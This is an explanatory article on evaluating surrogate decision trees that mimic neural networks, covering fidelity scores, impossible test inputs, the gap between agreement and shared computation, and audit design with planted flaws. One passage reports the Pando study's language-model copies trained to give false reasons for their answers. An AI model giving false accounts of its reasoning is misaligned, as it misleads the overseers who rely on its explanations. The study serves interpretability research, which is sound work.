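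A tree divides its inputs into regions, one for each leaf, and its R² can be high over all the inputs but zero within each region. Suppose a network's output rises steadily from 0 to 10 as one feature increases, and a tree copies it with ten equal steps. Over the whole range, the tree's R² is 0.99. Within any one leaf, the tree predicts a constant, so it explains none of the variation in the network's output and its R² is 0. The tree therefore can't explain why two applicants in the same leaf got different probabilities from the network, even if its overall R² is high.

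### Scores on inputs that cannot exist

A program that generates its own test inputs may generate impossible ones. Burger checked this with five numerical features from US census records: age, education, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 variations of the record by adding Gaussian noise. About 73% of the variations broke a physical constraint, usually because a capital gain or loss had become negative.

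If a person has no capital gains and no capital losses, symmetric noise makes each figure negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of the generated records. Burger also tried noise with the same correlations as the real data, but the violation rate was again about 73%, since correlated noise can fall below zero just as easily. Drawing whole records from the person's 150 nearest neighbours in the data produced no violations.

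Other generated inputs are possible but very unlikely. In breast-cancer data, the average radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger added noise to each separately, 66% of the generated inputs were unusual compared with real cases. Noise that kept the correlation reduced this to 12%. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, the two methods gave almost the same rate, about 7%.

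If the evaluation distribution contains impossible inputs, the fidelity score partly measures how well the tree copies the network on them. Suppose 73% of the test inputs are impossible, and the tree agrees with the network on 98% of those but on only 80% of the realistic ones. The reported fidelity would be 93%.

The problem is easy to avoid when real records are available. Bastani and colleagues generate inputs to grow their trees but measure fidelity on real cases set aside for testing. Unusual inputs are still useful for testing how a network behaves under strange conditions, as long as those inputs are described alongside the score.

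### Fidelity and accuracy

Even on realistic inputs, a faithful copy of a network is not always a good predictor. Suppose there are two classes, the network is right on 90% of inputs, and the tree agrees with it on 95%. The tree's accuracy can then be anywhere from 85%, if the network is right wherever they disagree, to 95%, if the network is wrong wherever they disagree.

Eshbaugh found a large loss of accuracy on medical insurance cost data, using a linear formula instead of a tree as the surrogate. Each model's accuracy was measured as R² against the true costs.

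| Model | Fidelity to the network (R²) | Accuracy (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 0.87 |
| Linear surrogate, trained on the network's outputs | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear model, trained on the true costs | – | 0.78 |

The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's output but predicted costs much less well than the linear model trained without the network. Much of the network's advantage must therefore have been in the 8% that the surrogate missed. The surrogate could be expected to do worse than the linear model, because ordinary regression on the true costs gives the linear formula with the smallest squared error on the training data.

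Trees have no such guarantee, because greedy splitting often misses the best tree. A tree trained with a network's help can therefore be more accurate than one trained on the data alone, as TREPAN's was on all four of its original tasks. Recent results are more mixed. Wang and Johansson compared ordinary greedy trees with trees that also learned from TabPFN, a large network for tabular data. To train the second kind, they added a copy of every training example, labelled at random using TabPFN's probabilities. The table gives the average AUC on true outcomes for 30 two-class tasks.

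| Training examples (at most) | Trees from the data alone | Trees with the network's labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.647 | 0.634 |
| 200 | 0.670 | 0.659 |
| 400 | 0.697 | 0.690 |
| 800 | 0.722 | 0.732 |
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 0.738 |

The network's labels seem to have hurt in small samples and helped in larger ones, but the differences are tiny. The comparison is also a weak test of surrogate trees, because half of each training set kept its original labels and drawing the others at random added noise that a network's hard labels don't have. The method also generated no new inputs, whereas TREPAN generates many. Wang and Johansson did not report how closely the trees agreed with TabPFN, so the results don't measure fidelity.

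Fidelity can also stay the same while the surrogate goes from less accurate than the network to more accurate. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices in areas with incomes in the middle 80%, then trained a linear surrogate to copy it. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth of areas. In the middle range, the typical error was 0.72 for the surrogate and 0.52 for the network. In the richest areas, which the network had not trained on, it was 0.84 for the surrogate and 0.93 for the network.

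### From agreement to computation

Someone who wants to explain a network may not care whether the tree predicts well. What matters then is the claim by Bastani and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that a tree which approximates a model well mirrors its computation. A fidelity score supports this only with two further assumptions. The full argument is:

- The tree and the network agree on the inputs in the evaluation sample.
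- They also agree on the other inputs that matter.
- Two models that give the same outputs compute them in the same way.
- Therefore the tree mirrors the network's computation.

A fidelity score measures how closely the tree agrees with the model on a sample of inputs. If the sample is random and large enough, the score is also good evidence of how closely they agree on other inputs from the same population. It is much weaker evidence about a different population.

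A tree can agree with a network on every record while using a different feature. Suppose a network refuses everyone with at least three late payments, and in the bank's records exactly those people also have a debt collector's file. A tree that tests only for the file will match all of the network's decisions on those records. If the bank then stops using debt collectors, the tree will approve everyone, while the network will still refuse anyone with at least three late payments.

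### Agreement on new kinds of input

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplified network still matches the original on unfamiliar inputs. They used Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A Transformer's attention step sets how much each earlier symbol in a text contributes to the next prediction. Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors that control this step, either by reducing them to a few dimensions or by replacing each with the nearest of a few typical vectors, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

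The first models had two layers and learned to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket. On new sequences with familiar patterns of opening and closing, the simplified model needed only four dimensions to make nearly all the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still closed brackets almost perfectly, but the simplified model's predictions often differed. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

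Another simplification, which kept only the strongest connection at each position, made the opposite error. It matched the original closely except on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. The simplified versions agreed with these models more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest for predictions that require tracking earlier code exactly, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name. Simplifying one part of the attention step left agreement on repeated names at 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. But deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference to agreement.

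These simplified models kept most of the original network. A surrogate tree keeps none of it, so it would presumably diverge at least as much on unfamiliar inputs, although the experiments did not test this. Eshbaugh's later housing results suggest that linear surrogates can also diverge on such inputs. Fidelity fell from about 0.65 to 0.29 in the poorest tenth of areas but did not fall in the richest tenth, although both were outside the training range. A score from familiar inputs therefore gives little indication of which new inputs will lower fidelity.

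### When the same outputs come from different computations

Even if a tree agreed with the network on every possible input, it would mirror the network's computation only if equal outputs implied equal methods. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that many evaluations of explanations rely on this idea without stating it. They call it the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state it to open it to criticism.

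Low fidelity is good evidence against a tree, because a tree and a network that give different outputs for the same input cannot be carrying out the same computation. But high fidelity does not show that their computations are the same. The ten-unit network for parity described earlier adds up all ten features in every hidden unit, while a tree with 1,024 leaves tests the features one at a time. The two agree on every input, so fidelity is 100% under any evaluation distribution, yet their steps have almost nothing in common. Even two trees can compute the same function with their tests in a different order.

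Trained networks also reach the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and keep only the remainder after division by 59. Some networks used a method the paper calls the Clock, which places each number on a circle and adds the two angles. Others used the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and finds which slice of the circle it falls in. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the slice gives the answer.

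With a single circle, the Pizza method can't distinguish the sums of pairs of opposite numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The networks solved this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could affect which method it learned.

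Soft outputs can distinguish a Clock network from a Pizza network when both always answer correctly, but hard labels cannot. In the Pizza method, unlike the Clock method, the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are, because their midpoint is closer to the centre when they are far apart. This is a further reason to report fidelity to both hard labels and soft outputs.

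Whether the two methods count as different computations depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks differ only in the details, because both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. A claim that a tree mirrors a network's computation would need to state the level at which the two are supposed to match, since they hardly ever match step by step.

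Even when researchers can inspect a network's internals, more than one explanation may fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and several algorithms fitted the same network equally well, even in tests that changed its internal values. Agreement between outputs alone therefore cannot single out one computation.

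Explanations with similar fidelity can also differ in practice. Burger fitted LIME's linear surrogates to a random forest after shuffling feature values between nearby records. The most important feature changed in 16% to 20% of the explanations, but the average squared difference from the forest's predictions stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Some of these changes were due to ordinary sampling variation, since a fresh sample without shuffling changed the most important feature in 8% of cases.

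### Agreeing on answers but not on reasons

Many readers of a surrogate tree want to know only which inputs the network's output depends on, not the network's algorithm. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that agree on answers also depend on the same inputs. They gave eleven language models yes-or-no questions about short passages and compared the models' log-odds for "yes". They then deleted one sentence at a time and compared how much each deletion changed each model's log-odds.

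For the typical pair of models, one model's log-odds explained 72% of the variance in the other's. The figure was only 45% for the effects of deleting sentences and 17% for the effects of deleting single words. Measurement noise cannot explain the low sentence figure, because the figure between repeated measurements was at least 91%.

Much of the agreement on answers resembled the base-rate problem. If two models both lean towards "yes" when the correct answer is yes, their outputs will be correlated even if they agree on nothing more specific. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions with the same correct answer, agreement on outputs fell to 50% for "yes" questions and 41% for "no" questions. Agreement on deletions stayed at about 43%, so most of the gap between the two measures disappeared. The researchers advise testing a surrogate at the level of the claim one wants to make.

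None of these models was a tree, and none was trained to copy another, so the figures do not predict how well a surrogate tree would do. But deleting a sentence resembles the earlier check for suspicious features, which changes one feature and reruns the network. If the deletion changes two models' outputs differently, the models disagree on inputs outside the original sample. A tree that tests the wrong feature often disagrees with its network on such inputs too.

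### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects surrogates as explanations in areas such as criminal justice and medicine, arguing that such explanations "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust it.

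If a network has learned a simple rule, a small tree can reproduce the network exactly, even though nobody could read that rule from the weights. It is therefore too strong to say that surrogates must be wrong. Rudin would respond that the tree should replace the network. That is good advice for whoever controls the system, but an outside auditor may not be able to make that change.

Anyone with access to both models can also partly address the worry about the 10% by running them on the case in question and checking whether they agree. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly propose judging explanations by degree, and accepting one for particular kinds of input even if it fails elsewhere. However, agreement on a single case shows only that the tree's output matches the network's, not that the tree's path reflects how the network reached that output.

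Rudin's more serious point is that a surrogate can make nearly the same predictions as a model while using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so COMPAS may depend on race only through those two factors. A surrogate in which a defendant's race accounts for a high score could match the predictions well and still be wrong about how COMPAS makes them.

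Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. This name also points to the best defence of surrogate trees, which is that a tree can support claims about a network's behaviour without the false assumption that the network computes its predictions as the tree does. For example, the truth of the claim "The network refuses most applicants with more than two late payments" does not depend on how the network reaches its decisions. To accept this claim from a tree, a reader needs to know only that the tree and the network agree on such applicants.

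Bastani and colleagues checked their own diabetes tree in this way. They took the forest's most common prediction for generated patients over a certain age to see whether it rated them as high-risk. They also switched off the smoking feature and checked whether the forest's average output fell, to see whether it predicted lower risk for smokers who quit. These tests could confirm what the tree suggested about the forest's behaviour, including its response to a change in one feature, but not that the forest's calculations resemble the tree's.

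The reply narrows what a tree can offer. An engineer who wants to correct a network by editing its weights needs to know how the network computes its outputs, and a summary of its predictions won't help much. Knowing the computation would also give a reason to expect the tree to be right about untested inputs. Without that knowledge, if a bank begins lending to students, the tree's old fidelity score gives little reason to trust its account of how the network treats them until someone runs both models on students' applications.

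## How to design an evaluation of a surrogate tree

An evaluation of a surrogate tree should start from the claim that the tree is meant to support, because a fidelity score supports only some claims about a network.

In an invented example, a bank's network uses 12 features of a loan application to output a probability of approval. The bank approves the 70% of applicants who score 0.5 or above. An auditor extracts a surrogate tree with 16 leaves that predicts the network's probabilities. The root tests income, and the tree tests late payments only on the low-income side. The auditor wants to conclude that late payments lower the probability of approval for people with low incomes but not for people with high incomes.

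### Start with the claim

The auditor's conclusion is about people who apply to this bank, so the evaluation should use recent, real applications. Evaluations of other claims would need different inputs.

| Claim | Inputs to test |
|---|---|
| The network refuses most low-income applicants with late payments | Recent applications |
| Some refused applicants would have got a loan with a clean record | Recent refusals, with late payments changed to 0 |
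| The network treats students like other applicants | Applications from students |
| The network never approves anyone with ten late payments | Every possible input with ten late payments |

Sampling cannot establish the last claim. If the network rejects all 3,000 randomly sampled inputs with ten late payments, it could still approve about one such input in 1,000. Only a proof covers every input, and proofs can take a lot of computation. Vidal and Ferry point out that even deciding whether one tree always agrees with a collection of trees is NP-hard.

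The auditor should also decide in advance what result would count against the tree. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets thresholds for simple rules meant to reproduce a network. Among other requirements, a rule's accuracy must be within three percentage points of the network's, and its kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance, must be at least 0.8. If the bank's network and the tree each approve 70% of applicants, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them by chance. A fidelity of 90% then gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.76, which is below the threshold. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the paper also counts how many rules would pass under different ones.

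The same paper requires a rule to keep matching the network after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network that the rule refers to. A tree refers to features instead, so a comparable test is to shuffle the features the tree never uses and check whether its predictions still match the network's.

### Keep four sets of data apart

| Applications | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 40,000 | Train the network |
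| Older, not used for the network | 10,000 | Fit the tree, along with any generated inputs |
| Recent | 4,000 | Choose the number of leaves |
| Recent | 4,000 | Score the finished tree |

A network can memorise its training examples, so its outputs for them may not be typical of its outputs for new applicants. The tree therefore needs inputs that the network was not trained on.

The last two sets are separate because the best-scoring tree probably owes part of its score to chance. Suppose 20 candidate trees all have a true fidelity of 90%, and the auditor scores each on 1,000 inputs. Chance typically moves a score by about 0.95 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would be about 1.8 points too high on average. Trees scored on the same inputs share some of their errors, which makes the bias smaller, but only scoring the chosen tree on fresh inputs removes it.

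An auditor can measure fidelity without knowing true outcomes, which helps in lending, where a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. When outcomes are known, the auditor should also report accuracy, because a surrogate can match a network closely and still predict poorly, as Eshbaugh found with insurance costs.

If people will use the tree on future cases, the test data should come from a later period than the training data. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models on stroke patients who joined a trial before April 1995 and tested them on patients who joined later. They kept all patients who joined in the same month in the same set.

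### How many test inputs are enough

For a random sample of independent inputs, the number needed for a 95% margin of error m is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²,

where p is the expected fidelity. At 90% fidelity, a margin of one percentage point takes about 3,460 inputs. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

Many published scores are based on far fewer test cases. Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on heart-disease data from 303 patients and measured a fidelity of 94.1%. The formula gives a margin of about 2.7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 91% to 97%. This margin is approximate because they used tenfold cross-validation, which combines the scores of ten trees extracted from networks with overlapping training data.

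Repeated observations of the same person contain less information than independent ones. Liu and Yang adjust for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If everyone in the bank's sample applied twice, and the tree's errors on the two applications had a correlation of 0.5, 4,000 applications would count as about 2,670 independent ones.

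Small groups need their own margin of error. If 5% of applicants are self-employed, a random sample of 4,000 contains about 200 of them, and the margin for this group is about 4.2 percentage points at 90% fidelity. To narrow this margin, the auditor can collect extra applications from the group, as long as the overall score weights the group by its normal share of applicants.

An evaluation that compares two surrogates should score them on the same inputs, because the difference in their fidelity then depends only on the inputs where exactly one of them matches the network. If these make up 8% of the 4,000 applications, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.9 percentage points. With a separate sample for each surrogate, it would be about 1.3 points.

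### Compare the tree with other surrogates

The auditor next plots fidelity against the number of leaves and adds other surrogates for comparison. These are the invented results for the bank, with fidelity measured by agreement on who gets a loan.

| Surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 70% |
| Additive surrogate | 91% |
| Greedy tree, 4 leaves | 82% |
| Greedy tree, 8 leaves | 87% |
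| Greedy tree, 16 leaves | 90% |
| Tree from a more thorough search, 16 leaves | 91% |
| Greedy tree, 64 leaves | 93% |
| Greedy tree, 1,000 leaves | 97% |

The auditor should plot fidelity against the number of leaves rather than depth. *ReasonX* reports that the number of leaves grows exponentially with depth in surrogates of a whole model, so a plot against depth understates how much larger the tree must be to gain fidelity. If splits can test several conditions, the auditor should count the conditions too. On the heart-disease data, TREPAN's trees had fewer internal nodes than C4.5's, but their tests contained more conditions in total (20.8 against 17.5 on average).

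Each comparison points to a different problem.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A constant does almost as well as the tree | The network nearly always gives the same answer |
| A much larger tree does much better | The small tree has too few leaves, or greedy splitting chose its splits badly |
| A better search finds a much better tree of the same size | Greedy splitting failed |
| Even a very large tree does badly | The features are unsuitable, or there are too few queries |
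| An additive surrogate does as well as the tree | The tree's interactions may not be real |

If a larger greedy tree does better, the auditor still can't tell whether the smaller tree had too few leaves or the search failed, because extra leaves can eventually make up for bad early splits. To tell which, the auditor also needs a better tree of the same size. Vidal and Ferry note that exact methods for finding optimal trees can be applied directly to a network's outputs in place of the true labels. For the bank, the more thorough search adds only one point, while going from 16 leaves to 1,000 adds seven, so the main problem is the number of leaves.

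Comparisons between different kinds of tree are harder to interpret. The neural trees of Bouyahia and Kalogeratos fitted better than greedy trees, but their gradual splits can represent functions that an ordinary tree of the same size cannot, so the better fit does not prove that greedy splitting failed.

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026) give a clear example of unsuitable features in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*. The task was to predict from a fifth-degree polynomial's coefficients whether it has one, three or five real roots. When both were trained on the true answers, a neural network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 84.3%, while decision trees reached only 59.9%.

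Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub then added one feature, which counts how often the polynomial changes sign from one turning point to the next. The curve must cross zero between two turning points with opposite signs, so this count is closely related to the number of roots. The trees reached 84.2% with this feature. The coefficients already contained the necessary information, but in a form that the trees could not use well.

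They also trained a network on 63 such features and extracted a tree with a fidelity of 98.9%. This network is different from the original, which received only coefficients, so the score does not show how well a tree could explain the original. An auditor who wants to try a new feature should give it to the tree and leave the network unchanged.

The additive surrogate is the most useful comparison for the bank. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) fitted such surrogates to networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. They explain that an additive surrogate captures whatever part of an interaction a sum can approximate, and that the rest, the pure interaction, remains as error.

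A good additive fit does not prove that interactions are absent, because a sum of single-feature effects may approximate much of a function that contains them. For example, if a network outputs 1 only when two features are both on, and each is independently on half the time, the best additive surrogate has an R² of 2/3. However, a tree that fits the network no better than an additive surrogate gives little reason to believe in the interactions it displays.

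### Test interactions on the network

To test the claim about income and late payments directly, the auditor takes 2,000 real applications and makes four copies of each, one for each combination of income (25,000 or 60,000) and late payments (none or three), leaving every other feature unchanged. The auditor then runs the network and the tree on all 8,000 copies and averages the probabilities of approval.

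| Income | Late payments | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 25,000 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 60,000 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 60,000 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Mixed difference | | 0.02 | 0.35 |

In the network, three late payments lower the probability by 0.32 at the low income and by 0.30 at the high income, so late payments and income hardly interact. In the tree, they lower it by 0.35 at the low income and not at all at the high income. The auditor's conclusion is wrong, even though the tree agrees with the network on 90% of decisions. The agreement rate doesn't reveal the error because probabilities of 0.60 and 0.88 both lead to approval.

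The network and the tree must be compared on the same scale, since turning the network's averages into class decisions would create an interaction.

An average can also hide interactions that differ between applicants. If the mixed difference were 0.4 for half the applicants and −0.4 for the other half, its average would be 0. The auditor should therefore report how much the mixed difference varies between applicants, and check whether the tree and the network give similar values for each applicant.

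An evaluation should test every pair of features, not just those that appear together in the tree, because the tree may have missed some interactions. Twelve features make 66 pairs. At 8,000 runs per pair, that takes 528,000 runs, which is manageable for a small network.

Some of the altered rows may describe people who could not exist. Burger separates physically impossible inputs from those that only break a dataset's selection rules or its way of recording values. When LIME's own generator varied census records with six features, 0.2% of the variations were impossible, 4.5% described people outside the survey's criteria for age or working hours, and more than 99.9% contained a fraction where the survey records whole numbers.

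The auditor should flag each kind, report how many rows it affects, and repeat the calculation without the impossible rows. If few rows remain, the auditor cannot tell from the data whether the two features interact among real applicants.

### Test noise in several places

The auditor can find out how noise affects the tree by introducing it deliberately, one source at a time, and extracting the tree again.

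- **Fresh queries.** Keep the network and draw a new query sample.
- **Wrong labels for the tree.** Keep the network and flip 5% of the class labels used to train the tree. If the tree learns from numerical outputs, replace one in 200 with an extreme value instead.
- **Wrong labels for the network.** Flip 5% of the repayment records and train the network again.
- **A new random seed.** Train the network again on the original records.

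When the labels used to train the tree contain errors, the auditor should still score the tree against the network's real outputs. Otherwise, if 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect copy of the network would appear wrong 5% of the time. Concentrating the errors in one group, such as a single bank branch, is also useful because scattered errors tend to cancel out. After retraining the network, the auditor should reuse the same query inputs so that any change in the tree comes from the network.

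Structure and predictions need separate columns. The table shows invented results for three of the tests, each with 20 trees.

| Change | Trees with the most common top three splits | Agreement between two trees | Fidelity to the tree's own network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh queries | 17 | 96% | 90% |
| Fresh queries, 5% of labels flipped | 13 | 95% | 89% |
| Network retrained with a new seed | 7 | 92% | 90% |

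Fidelity hardly changes, while the splits at the top change a lot. Similarly, in the simulation described earlier, Zhou and colleagues found that extra queries made the tree's structure more stable but hardly changed its fidelity. Twenty trees give only a rough estimate, since a result of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 95%.

The meaning of the last row depends on the claim. If the auditor is examining one deployed network, variation between retrained networks is not a fault in the tree. If the claim is about what any network of this kind would learn from the data, a set of splits that appears in only 7 of 20 trees is poor support for it. The auditor should also check how often the retrained networks agree with one another. If they agree on only 93% of applicants, the auditor cannot expect faithful trees to agree much more often.

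### Score the places where the tree is likely to fail

The overall score should come with separate scores for important groups, for inputs near the network's class boundary and for data from new settings.

| Applications | Share of recent applications | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All recent | 100% | 90% |
| Network's probability between 0.4 and 0.6 | 12% | 61% |
| All other probabilities | 88% | 94% |
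| Self-employed applicants | 5% | 78% |
| Applicants in a new region | – | 81% |

A low score near the boundary is common and not always serious, since the network may output 0.49 and the tree 0.52. Reporting the average gap between the two probabilities shows whether the disagreements are this small. But people near the boundary are also the most likely to ask why they did not get a loan, and in this example the tree gives the wrong decision for 39% of them.

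The auditor should choose the groups before seeing the results. Suppose a tree's true fidelity is 90% in each of 100 groups, and each group has 200 test inputs. The lowest measured fidelity would be around 85% by chance alone. If a search through many groups finds one with low fidelity, the auditor should confirm the result on new test inputs.

A tree that closely matches a network in one setting may match it less well on data from another. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub tested networks on polynomials with coefficients up to ten times larger than in training. For fourth-degree polynomials, the network's balanced accuracy fell from 95.4% to 83.1%, while decision trees with the right algebraic features remained perfectly accurate. These trees were not surrogates, but because they were always right, their agreement with the network, averaged over the classes, must have fallen by the same 12 points.

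### Plant a known answer

All these checks compare the tree with a network that nobody fully understands. If the network contains a three-way interaction that the tree misses and the auditor never thinks to test, the tree may still pass. The strongest check uses a network with a known rule or flaw, so the auditor can compare the tree with the features, thresholds and interactions it should contain.

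One way to evaluate a surrogate tree is to train a network on labels from a chosen rule. The auditor could keep the bank's real applications, which preserves the usual correlations between features, but relabel them with a rule such as "refuse anyone with more than two late payments unless they have a guarantor". The network may not learn the rule exactly, so the auditor must check the network's outputs against the rule before attributing any difference between the rule and the tree to the tree.

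Another way is to change the training data so that a known pattern should appear. Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained networks on pneumonia data in which measurements such as breathing rate were grouped into ranges. Their additive surrogates received only the ungrouped values, but the fitted curves still had steps at the edges of the ranges. In the same test, a good surrogate tree should place its thresholds at those edges.

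A third way is to add a known change to the output of a trained network. The auditor then knows exactly what was added, but not how the rest of the network works.

A method that recovers planted rules may still fail on the real network, which may be more complicated. Missing them is more informative, because a method that misses a simple planted interaction is unlikely to be reliable for a harder one.

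### Pando: decision trees planted in language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, Google's two-billion-parameter language model, to follow known decision trees. Each copy answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields such as brand and price. The trees were one to four levels deep, and a tree of depth d used d of the ten fields. They kept only copies that followed their tree on more than 95% of test inputs. To confirm which fields a copy used, they redrew each field's value 10,000 times with the others fixed, and counted the field as used if the output changed more than 1% of the time.

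Zhong and colleagues tested how well several kinds of surrogate could predict a copy's answers to 90 new inputs from its answers to ten. Most used one language model to write a rule in words and another to apply it. For comparison, a program generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that matched all ten known answers, and predicted the new answers by a vote among them.

The table covers copies that were not trained to explain their answers. Fidelity is agreement with the copy on new inputs. The field score is an F1 that balances missed fields against wrongly included ones. The last two columns are for rules whose writer also saw the results of relevance patching. This method uses the model's internal calculations to estimate how much each field contributed to an answer.

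| Depth of planted tree | Voting trees: fidelity | Voting trees: field score | Written rule: fidelity | Written rule: field score | With relevance patching: fidelity | With relevance patching: field score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 93.0% | 94.4% | 92.5% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 76.2% | 83.9% | 75.5% | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 66.2% | 57.8% | 64.5% | 44.5% | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 58.2% | 45.0% | 57.2% | 34.0% | 60.8% | 56.7% |

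At depth four, trees that matched the copy on all ten known inputs did little better than guessing on new ones. This illustrates why fitting and scoring need separate data. It is weak evidence against surrogate trees in general, because ten inputs cannot reach all 16 leaves of a planted tree of depth four. Someone who can run a network thousands of times can fit a surrogate tree to far more inputs.

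The surrogates had high fidelity and found the right fields when the planted trees were shallow, and did worse on both as the trees got deeper. But fidelity was a poor measure of which surrogate was better at a given depth. At depth four, relevance patching raised the written rules' fidelity by only 3.6 points but their field score by 22.7. A method that copied the answer of the most similar known input had a fidelity of 59.0%, slightly above the voting trees, although it identifies no rule.

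The researchers also trained some copies to give true reasons for their answers and others to give false ones. Rules based partly on the copies' own reasons had an average fidelity of 81.8% when the reasons were true and 73.1% when they were false. In the second case, rules written from the ten answers alone did better, at 75.0%.

### A blinded audit of clinical models

Liu and Yang planted flaws in models trained on patient data from a large stroke trial. They first trained four kinds of model, including neural networks, to predict two outcomes from 25 features. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models, which gave 32 models in total. One copy underestimated the risk for a particular subgroup, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary value, such as age 69.

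The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could run each model on any inputs it chose but had no access to the model's internals, and it was not told which models were flawed. It audited every model three times. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging its answers before the first run, and a program applied them.

Each audit produced a list of problems and a surrogate, which was a long formula rather than a tree. The formula added up the effects of single features and products of pairs of features. Half of the formulas had 128 terms or more. The formulas reproduced the models' log-odds on later patients with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a 42-term formula fitted by an analyst.

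The audits found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so the evidence amounts to finding 23 of 24 flaws. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaws found all 24.

| Kind of model | Average R² of the surrogate | Flawed models in which the audits found the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 5 of 6 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.990 | 6 of 6 |
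| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 6 of 6 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 6 of 6 |

Fidelity was high and the audits found nearly every flaw, but higher fidelity did not go with better detection. The audits missed only one flaw, which was in a logistic regression, the kind of model that the surrogates copied best. They found every flaw in the neural networks, which the surrogates copied worst. One miss is too few to establish a pattern, and the missed flaw was also the smallest of the planted reversals. The flaws counted as found were those in the list of problems, so the result does not show that someone could have found them by reading the surrogate.

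A surrogate can omit a flaw and still score well. One neural network predicted too low a risk for women who had lost half their field of vision. These women made up 8% of patients, and the flaw lowered their predicted log-odds by 1. If the model's log-odds have a variance of 2 across all patients, a surrogate that ignores the flaw but is otherwise perfect has an average squared error of 0.08 × 1² = 0.08 and an R² of 1 − 0.08/2 = 0.96.

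False alarms were the main weakness. The program could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed the check set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The audits listed more problems per run for models without a planted flaw (17.3) than for models with one (10.0). But when an audit found the planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first.

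Anyone who tests surrogate trees this way should therefore also include unaltered networks. In the bank example, the auditor could give readers trees from 20 flawed networks and 20 unaltered ones, without telling them which is which, and count the flaws they find and the flaws they report that don't exist. Readers should not know what kinds of flaw to expect. In the clinical audit, GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the three kinds of problem to report, so the audit does not show how well the model would have done without that help.

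### What to report

Burger recommends reporting fidelity, the validity of generated inputs and the stability of the explanation separately, because combining them would require a judgement about how much each matters for a particular use. Herbinger and colleagues also treat fidelity, stability and the ability to capture interactions as separate questions. A report on a surrogate tree should state:

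- the claim that the tree supports and the population it applies to
- how the researchers chose or generated the queries, and how many were impossible
- the number of independent test inputs and the margin of error
- fidelity to the network's decisions and probabilities, along with accuracy where true outcomes exist
- the number of leaves, and the scores of a constant, an additive surrogate, a much larger tree and a better-searched tree of the same size
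- the mixed difference in both the network and the tree for each interaction that the report mentions
- how much the tree's structure and its predictions change with new queries, added errors and retraining
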